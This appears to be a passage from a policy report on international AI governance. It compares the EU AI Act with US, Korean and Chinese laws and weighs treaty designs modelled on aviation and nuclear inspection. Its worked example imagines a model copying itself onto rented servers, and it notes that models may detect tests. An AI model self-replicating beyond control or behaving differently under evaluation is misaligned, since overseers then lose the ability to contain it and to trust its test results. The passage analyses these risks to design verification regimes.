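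The first full copy in a large Asian economy therefore took eight years. At that pace, it is too early to expect a similar copy of the AI Act, which entered into force in 2024. Countries with close trade ties to the EU copied the most, as Siegmann and Anderljung predicted would happen with AI.

Since 1981, members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, have had to accept each other's chemical safety studies if the laboratories followed agreed test methods and quality rules, so a rat study done in Lyon counts in Seoul. AI developers lack this advantage because no comparable agreement exists for bias tests or cyberattack evaluations, and one would be hard to write while developers still choose their own tests and limits.

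Even with shared methods, a file prepared for one regulator may not be usable with another. When the UK left the EU, its rules were almost word for word the same as the EU's, but it lost access to the data in ECHA's files. British companies faced buying the rights to studies they had already relied on for the EU. The government put the likely cost at around £2 billion and postponed the deadlines.

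### What other laws make developers show

Several laws now require AI developers to show something, but they differ in who gets to see it.

| Law | Developer must publish | Developer must file | Approval before release | May the regulator test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | A summary of training content | Documentation on request; for the most advanced models, a notification and incident reports | No | Yes |
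| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and transparency reports | Serious incidents; summaries of risk assessments on internal use | No | No such power |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | Serious incidents, and whatever later rules add | No | No express power |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Mainly notices to users | Results of safety work on the largest models; records on demand | No | It may inspect records and premises, with no express power to test models |
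| China's rules for public generative AI | Little | A safety assessment before launch | Yes, in practice | Yes |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must follow the framework they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The public can read the framework, which the EU does not guarantee, but no California official can demand the test records behind it. Developers must also send summaries about models in internal use, which the EU's rules may not cover.

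Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, and New York followed it closely. New York's version may grow stricter because it gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes a clause that lets the state's new office accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting. The clause does not mention foreign laws, so a company that has reported an incident to Brussels must still report it in New York.

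South Korea's act took effect in January 2026. Developers whose models took at least 10^26 operations to train must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a domestic agent, similar to the representative the EU requires. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, which gives a company the size of Google little financial reason to comply.

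China goes furthest. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to assess the service's safety and file the result with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Officials also put their own questions to the model, and the company cannot launch the service until they accept the filing. A 2024 Chinese standard sets pass marks, which the EU lacks. The company must test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

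If the evidence leaves officials unsure, the service does not launch, so Chinese developers bear something close to a burden of persuasion. Much of what they must prove, though, is that the model will not produce politically forbidden content. The Chinese example is mainly useful for showing that a state can make hundreds of services pass a test before release, and that it can set a fixed pass mark when it has decided exactly what to measure.

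### Federal pre-emption in the United States

Congress could override (pre-empt) the state laws but has not done so. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast, none of the main federal actions up to late November was a statute.

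The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would itself require frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill as introduced would bar states from adding new substantive duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its co-sponsor Lori Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would leave more protective state laws standing. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new House with a Democratic majority takes over in January.

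If Congress blocked the state laws and put nothing in their place, American developers that sell in Europe would still have to document their models for the AI Office, because Congress cannot pre-empt EU law. American regulators would then have less information about those models than European regulators.

### Recognition agreements and trade rules

Article 39 lets the EU authorise foreign bodies to do the work of notified bodies, if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the same or equivalent requirements. The EU already has mutual recognition agreements of this kind with Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United States and others, for goods like machinery and telecoms equipment. Under these agreements, a Canadian laboratory can certify that a machine meets EU rules, but the EU does not accept Canadian rules as equivalent to its own.

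They would help a maker of AI medical devices, which may need an outside certificate. They would not help the provider of the Toronto recruitment tool, because the Act lets it assess itself, or providers of general-purpose models, because those models need no conformity assessment.

The agreements also depend on politics. The EU and the US signed theirs in 1998, and the parts on electrical safety and medical devices never worked properly. In May 2021, after Switzerland ended talks on a broader treaty, the EU did not update the Swiss agreement to cover its new medical device law. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU almost immediately.

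World trade law limits the requirements the EU can place on foreign products. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, product rules must not discriminate against foreign goods or restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires, and countries should build on international standards where these are suitable. The EU notified other members of the draft AI Act under this agreement. The European committee wrote its own standard for managing AI, EN 18286, because the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, concerns an organisation's own objectives more than the safety of a product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company in Toronto no presumption of conformity.

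A complaint would face two obstacles. The agreement covers goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet may count as a service, which falls under different rules. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear new cases, so the losing side can stall a ruling by appealing.

### American objections and the EU's answer

In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) makes the industry's case that American firms bear most of the compliance costs and the risk of fines because they are the leading suppliers of models and systems to the EU. Nagrath argues that this could deter investment and help China catch up. The Commission once estimated that the high-risk rules would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a system, and a study it had ordered put the figure as high as 17 percent. There is no comparable official figure for models.

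The argument about China is weaker than the one about cost. A Chinese developer has the same duties as an American one if it sells in Europe, and gives up the revenue if it doesn't. American firms pay more in total because they earn more in Europe. Fixed costs burden smaller American companies, but they also burden smaller European ones.

The US government has objected in stronger terms. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. That month the FTC's chairman also wrote to more than a dozen technology firms that weakening Americans' privacy or free speech to satisfy foreign laws might break US law. The letters concerned online speech and encryption, but the same reasoning would weaken the de facto Brussels effect. If an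 American regulator can punish a company for applying European rules in the US, the company is safer offering separate European and American versions of its product.

The Commission answered the tariff threat by asserting the EU's sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its own territory. It also points out that its rules apply to everyone who sells there, including the French developer Mistral. Yet in November 2025 it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the delay became law in July 2026. The official reason was that standards were late, which was true. American pressure may also have made the decision easier, but outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

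### Where market access stops working

Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15 percent of the global AI market. Developers that sell worldwide will do a lot of paperwork to keep access to the EU, but a developer with no European customers has no sales there to lose. The AI Office cannot ask a company that sells only in China for its test results, and the EU cannot threaten to withdraw a product that was never on its market. The same is true of a government laboratory, or of a company that does not release its strongest model.

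Fines don't help much either. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet, including photos of Europeans. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview argued that EU law didn't apply to it, since it had no office or customers in the EU. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that Clearview had ignored the decisions.

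Stricter rules can give developers more reason to avoid the EU market. A developer that expects trouble with the AI Office over a dangerous model can exclude Europe from the launch, as Meta and Tencent did in their licences. The Office then loses its right to evidence about that model, but an attacker in another country can still use it against a European hospital.

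## Could a treaty put the same burden on developers or states?

A treaty could cover a developer that stays out of the EU market if the country where it works has signed. Making that developer prove its compliance would be harder, because the EU relies on institutions that independent states mostly do not share.

### What the EU's arrangement depends on

The AI Act can make companies produce evidence because six conditions hold:

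- the company is within reach of the law;
- it can lose access to a market it wants;
- the law defines the file in advance;
- an inspector can check the file and the model;
- silence can cost as much as a breach;
- a court can settle disputes between the company and the regulator.

The EU's documentation requirement would be the easiest part for an international body to match. A treaty annex could list what developers must record, much as Annex XI of the Act does. Governments are also working on common test methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph lists the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea among its members. Requiring every developer to file the same report in advance, say twice a year, would also help diplomacy, because asking for one wouldn't be an accusation.

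The body could also have inspectors, but they would need the host state's permission to enter the country. Under nuclear treaties, states can even reject individual inspectors. The Commission, by contrast, can order a provider to open its model to testing.

An international body would have much less hold over a developer than the EU does. Treaties normally bind the states that sign them, so the body would have to reach a developer through its government. It would have no market of its own from which to exclude the developer and no way to collect a fine. A treaty can make refusing to answer the body's questions a breach, but other governments would have to penalize the refusal.

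A company fined by the Commission can go to the EU's Court of Justice without anyone's consent. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, can decide a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The lack of a comparable court would also matter to developers, since a duty to prove compliance is easier to accept when judges can overrule the regulator.

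The ICJ's case law also favours the accused. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that a mill in Uruguay was polluting the river between them, and argued that a precautionary approach should make Uruguay prove the mill harmless. The ICJ declined to reverse the burden. The court is more flexible about proof when the accused state holds the evidence. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), mines in Albanian waters had killed 44 sailors on British warships. Because a victim often cannot get direct proof from inside another state's territory, the court let Britain rely on indirect evidence, and Albania lost. Even so, the court held that control over the territory did not by itself shift the burden of proof.

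So if states want the developer's side to lose a close case, they have to write that into the treaty.

### How aviation and nuclear inspectors divide the work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards for aviation. Each country's regulator certifies airlines, licenses pilots and inspects aircraft. Since 1999 ICAO has audited those regulators. Its auditors work through several hundred standard questions, such as whether the regulator employs enough qualified inspectors and follows up on the defects they find. If the auditors visit an airline, they do so to check the regulator's work.

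These audits matter because countries don't have to accept each other's certificates unless the certificates rest on standards at least as strict as ICAO's. In 2015 the auditors found that Thailand's regulator had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and that December the American regulator, the FAA, downgraded Thailand's rating. ICAO never had to prove that a particular aircraft was unsafe, and it lifted its warning in October 2017, after Thailand had begun recertifying its airlines from scratch.

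This kind of audit is a weaker check on a regulator that looks good on paper. The United States has long scored well in these audits, yet the FAA let Boeing approve much of the 737 MAX itself.

As in aviation, national regulators produce the files for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but its inspectors check the nuclear material as well as the regulator. The operator of a nuclear plant measures and records its uranium and plutonium, and the national authority collects the records and reports them to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors then verify the reports with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits.

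The IAEA's standard agreement also lets the agency's governing board report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but it does not need evidence of a weapon. A state can therefore be reported just for leaving the question open, which is very close to carrying the burden of persuasion.

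North Korea tested this clause. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, less than two months after the request, the agency's board found it in breach. The Security Council then asked North Korea to reconsider, but imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

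Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of a site in another member state. The inspected state must then make every reasonable effort "to demonstrate its compliance", and the AI Act also uses the verb "demonstrate". By 2025 no member had demanded such an inspection. Governments seem to worry that a false alarm would embarrass them and that the accused state would retaliate, so a right that depends on one state publicly accusing another may go unused.

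### Three designs for AI

The first design is an international agency with the AI Office's role, but worldwide. Developers would send it their files, and its staff would test their models. It would go further than the IAEA, which gets its reports from governments rather than directly from the operators of nuclear facilities.

The second comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. The proposal borrows from ICAO, the International Maritime Organization, which does similar work for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which rates countries on how well they fight money laundering. A state would keep its certificate if its laws met agreed minimum standards and its regulator could enforce them. Other members would refuse imports whose supply chains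 contain AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states advanced chips.

In one version of the proposal, national regulators issue three kinds of licence. Anyone who trains a model using more than about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, needs a licence and must submit plans beforehand, including the data and hardware. Firms that train large models also need a company licence, for which they must show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules before. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips need a licence too, and may not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Licensing data centres would give regulators a second set of records, which the AI Office lacks, to compare with the developer's own.

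In the third design, each state promises to impose the duty in its own law and lets the other states review how well it does so. The closest example is the Council of Europe's AI convention, a human rights treaty open to states around the world, although its duties are looser than the AI Act's.

| | International agency | Certification of states | National duty with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's file goes to | The agency | The national regulator | The national regulator |
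| The state must show | That it gives inspectors access | That its regulator works | That it has passed the law and applies it |
| Who tests the model | The agency | The national regulator, or the organisation if a state asks it to | The national regulator |
| Who decides on a complaint | The agency's board | The certifying organisation | The accused state, with comments from reviewers |
| If nobody produces evidence | The board reports a breach to the members | The state loses its certificate and, with it, trade | The reviewers publish criticism |

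Trager and colleagues favour certification partly because it needs little new power. The Financial Action Task Force has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but in 2021 economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that being placed on its "grey list" cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group could begin certification and let others join.

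Trager and colleagues would also make enforcement a condition of certification, so a state that kept buying from uncertified countries could lose its own certificate. Sanctions normally fail because each country hopes the others will bear the cost. Under this rule, a country that wants to avoid enforcing has to persuade the rest to change the rules. They concede that if one key market left, others could follow until the strict version collapsed.

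The import ban is the weakest part. Customs officers can turn back a shipment of chemicals, but a recruitment tool might contain a small model trained on the outputs of a banned one, and nothing in the finished product would reveal it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than goods. A ban on chip exports is easier to enforce, since chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones.

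### State A's complaint against state B

Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to run a model outside a sealed laboratory if it can copy itself to external computers and keep running there without human help. A hosting company in state A then finds a language model on 30 servers that somebody rented with stolen card details. The files suggest that it is an unreleased model from a developer in state B. Either the model copied itself there, which would show that the developer broke the treaty, or a thief stole it and installed it. The developer's logs would probably show which happened, but they are in state B.

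If there is an international agency, state A gives it copies of the 30 servers to show that its suspicion has some basis. The agency already has the developer's last report, which describes 300 attempts to make the model copy itself, all of which failed. It demands the logs within 30 days and sends two inspectors to repeat the test. If the logs show that a stolen staff password was used to move the files, the board closes the case against the model, though it may have questions about the developer's security. If someone has deleted the logs, the board can still report that it was unable to verify compliance, provided the treaty has a clause like the IAEA's. Otherwise the board would have to prove that the model copied itself, which it could not do.

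If the developer sends nothing, state B has to force it to comply, because only state B has police and courts on its territory. If state B won't do so, the agency reports a breach by state B, and the other members decide what happens next.

With certification, the organisation would first question state B's regulator rather than examine the logs. It would ask whether the model had a licence, when the regulator heard about the servers, whether it demanded the logs and what it concluded. If the regulator had seized the logs within a week and fined the developer, state B would keep its certificate even though the developer had broken the rule. If the regulator had done nothing for 90 days, state B could lose it. If 40 companies in state B sold €5 billion of AI products a year to other members, losing the certificate would end those sales for all 40, including the 39 that had nothing to do with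 the incident.

State B's companies would then put a lot of pressure on their government. State A would suffer too if its hospitals use software from state B. Thailand was small enough that other states could turn away its airlines without much harm to themselves, but the certifying organisation would find it much harder to suspend the United States or China.

Under a national duty and review, state A writes to state B and waits. State B's regulator demands the logs under its own law, decides the case and mentions it in state B's next report to the other members. State A may never see the logs. If the developer refuses to hand them over, state B can fine it. If state B chooses not to, the reviewers can criticise state B in public. State A could go to the ICJ only if the treaty or state B allowed it. State A would initially bear the burden of proof, though *Corfu Channel* would give it some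 help in meeting that burden.

Review works best when the accused government is willing but slow or short of skills. An agency would add independent testing of the model, and certification would add a penalty for refusing. Negotiators could combine all three. National regulators would collect the files, international inspectors would retest the model after a credible complaint, and a state that blocked them would lose its certificate. This combination would best address state A's complaint, but it would also require governments to give up the most.

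### Companies that answer only to their governments

Treaties usually place obligations on states rather than on companies such as AI developers, but there are some exceptions. The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, signs contracts directly with companies, and a special chamber of an international tribunal can hear their disputes. Each company also needs a state to sponsor it and supervise its work.

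The companies accept this because they want something the Authority controls. Even so, in April 2025 the mining firm The Metals Company applied for a permit from the United States, which never joined the treaty, instead of waiting for the Authority. AI developers don't need an international body's consent to train a model, and some could move to a country outside an AI treaty. The AI treaty's members would have to control something developers can't take with them or easily replace, such as supplies of new chips.

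In most cases, then, a developer under the treaty would have to show its government that it complies, and the government would have to show the other states that it checked. Outsiders can more easily judge whether the government has met its duty, because they can see whether a regulator has staff, powers and a record of cases. But a government that competes in AI may prefer not to find anything wrong with its leading company.

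### Secrets, and projects that belong to the state

Governments will fear, with some reason, that inspectors are spies. Trager and colleagues expect that some states might use monitoring to learn what rival firms can do. They note that the major powers had a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others, whereas their interests in AI regulation diverge. They propose that domestic regulators deal with the companies, so that the files stay in the country. That protects secrets well, but state A then has to trust state B's regulator, so the original problem of trust between states remains.

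Nuclear and chemical inspectors work under "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment or switch off screens that have nothing to do with the inspection. AI is harder to shield. An inspector can weigh a can of plutonium without learning how to build a bomb, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the entire product and can run it. Inspectors could instead run agreed tests on the developer's own computers, with no outside connection, and leave with only the scores. A treaty could not rely on such tests until engineers found a way to assure inspectors that the tested model is the one the company uses.

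Military projects raise a bigger difficulty. If state B replies that the model belongs to its defence ministry, the complaint fails under Trager and colleagues' plan, which covers only civilian AI. The AI Act has a similar exemption, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable ones across its sample. The paper leaves defence out of its counts because many defence rules are unpublished, so researchers cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

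Trager and colleagues defend limiting their proposal to civilian AI by arguing that private companies build most of the leading models, so they expect the serious risks to appear in those companies first. They add that governments could later use what they learn from regulating companies to regulate armies. This is a fair reason to start with companies. But developers and their governments may learn to exploit the military exemption, since a company with one defence contract could describe its most worrying model as military research. A treaty could at least require the state to declare that such a project exists and to name an official responsible for keeping it within the exemption. The state would not have to open the project's files.

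The nuclear precedent is discouraging. The IAEA has comprehensive safeguards agreements with states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers choose what it can inspect on their territory. A treaty that gave the leading AI states similar privileges would exempt the places where the most capable models are.

A state can also refuse inspections, as North Korea did. A clause on refusal is still useful because outsiders can tell whether inspectors got in, even though they can't tell whether the model copied itself. But the IAEA has to send its findings to the Security Council, where the United States and China, the states with the most advanced AI developers, each hold a veto. Certification avoids the veto because each country closes its own market under its own law.

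### Proving that a capability is absent

Compliance with the AI Act mostly depends on whether the developer followed a sound process. Under a ban on models that can copy themselves, the developer would instead have to show that its model cannot do this. The EU does not require such proof from developers even for the AI practices it prohibits, where the authority has to prove the violation.

The developer in state B ran 300 attempts and saw no success. That doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this at 5 percent, a common cut-off in statistics, gives roughly

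*n* = 3 / *p*

If a model fails to copy itself in all 300 test attempts, the developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 1 in 100. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. A model with a true rate just below 1 in 1,000 could still copy itself almost 1,000 times over a million tasks that gave it the opportunity.

The sum is also valid only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same in both. Neither condition is safe to assume, because a better prompt or a new tool can bring out an ability that nobody had found, and recent models often infer that they may be in a test.

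Treaty negotiators could avoid the problem by defining the limit as a test result. A model would exceed the limit if it succeeded in more than, say, 2 of 3,000 attempts on an agreed set of tasks. A developer could then prove compliance by showing the test result. The limit would work only as well as the test, and someone would have to keep the tasks secret from developers and replace them as models improve.

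Negotiators could also keep the demand for proof and accept that it may act as a ban. If developers must show that a model lacks a dangerous ability and no available method can show this, the treaty in effect bans every model capable enough that it might have the ability. Some supporters of red lines would welcome that. Governments should then debate the requirement openly as a ban, since calling it a documentation duty would mislead the people who have to vote on it.

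### Where diplomacy stands

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has the only binding treaty devoted to AI that is open to states around the world. Its 46 members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States (Irish Tech News). The treaty had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, when Albania signed (Council of Europe, 2026).

Far fewer have ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. At the end of June, the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database showed no ratification by Canada, Japan, Israel, Iceland or six other signatories. The journal eucrim, which covers European criminal law, reports that the convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU counts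 towards the five but not the three.

The convention would do little for state A. Its parties must make developers and users of AI manage and document risks to human rights, and must then report to a conference of the parties. It provides no inspectors or penalties. Parties need not apply it to national security work, and they can choose whether to apply its principles to private companies directly or to deal with those companies by other means. The EU attached a declaration on private actors when it ratified.

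In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, published a more ambitious proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that states could verify and enforce. Less than a month before that deadline, no such agreement exists. Two organisations behind the call, CeSIA and The Future Society, also signed the November 2026 open letter to the EU's leaders. Uuk reports that the letter asks them to fully enforce the AI Act and to back a Technology Stability Board, a Canadian proposal.

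Canada has promoted that board all autumn. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea of an international safety organisation with his G7 counterparts in September (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he told reporters that the world needs the board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. It has no treaty and no power over banks, but it coordinates national regulators, and its member countries review one another. If Canada copies it closely, the new board would be the third design without a legally binding commitment. It would be quick to set up but easy to ignore.

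The EU has also renewed its push for a global pact. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the EU hopes the US will be more open to one now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. Commissioner Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, expected it to take time. Congress could help with funding or domestic rules, but the US president negotiates treaties and can decline to do so.

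The Trump administration opposes any new institution to govern AI. In September a White House official said that Washington would urge the G20 not to create one, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). The G20's technology ministers met in North Carolina that week and adopted a consensus statement on AI and other technologies that warned against overly strict rules, the Thai news service RYT9 reported. Three weeks later, 20 countries called at the UN for stronger oversight while the United States rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

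American companies have taken a different position from their government. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that in June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards. Such a coalition could be the small group that Trager and colleagues have in mind. It would leave out China unless its members chose otherwise, so state B in the example might well be a country that never joined.

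China says it wants global governance of AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible home. The proposal emphasized sharing the technology with poorer countries and coordinating rules, and did not include inspections of Chinese developers. The gap between China and the United States grew over the following year, judging by Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

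Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, met President Xi Jinping on 17 November. They agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian summary of the meeting included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). The next day, at a summit in Shenzhen, Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). He had proposed shared monitoring methods and exchanges about AI incidents. Either would be useful to state A but would not oblige state B to hand over the logs.

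The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami in December, under an American presidency. Stan points out that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but that national regulators cite its language when they act at home, and that a sentence in a G20 statement opposing new oversight bodies would be hard to undo.
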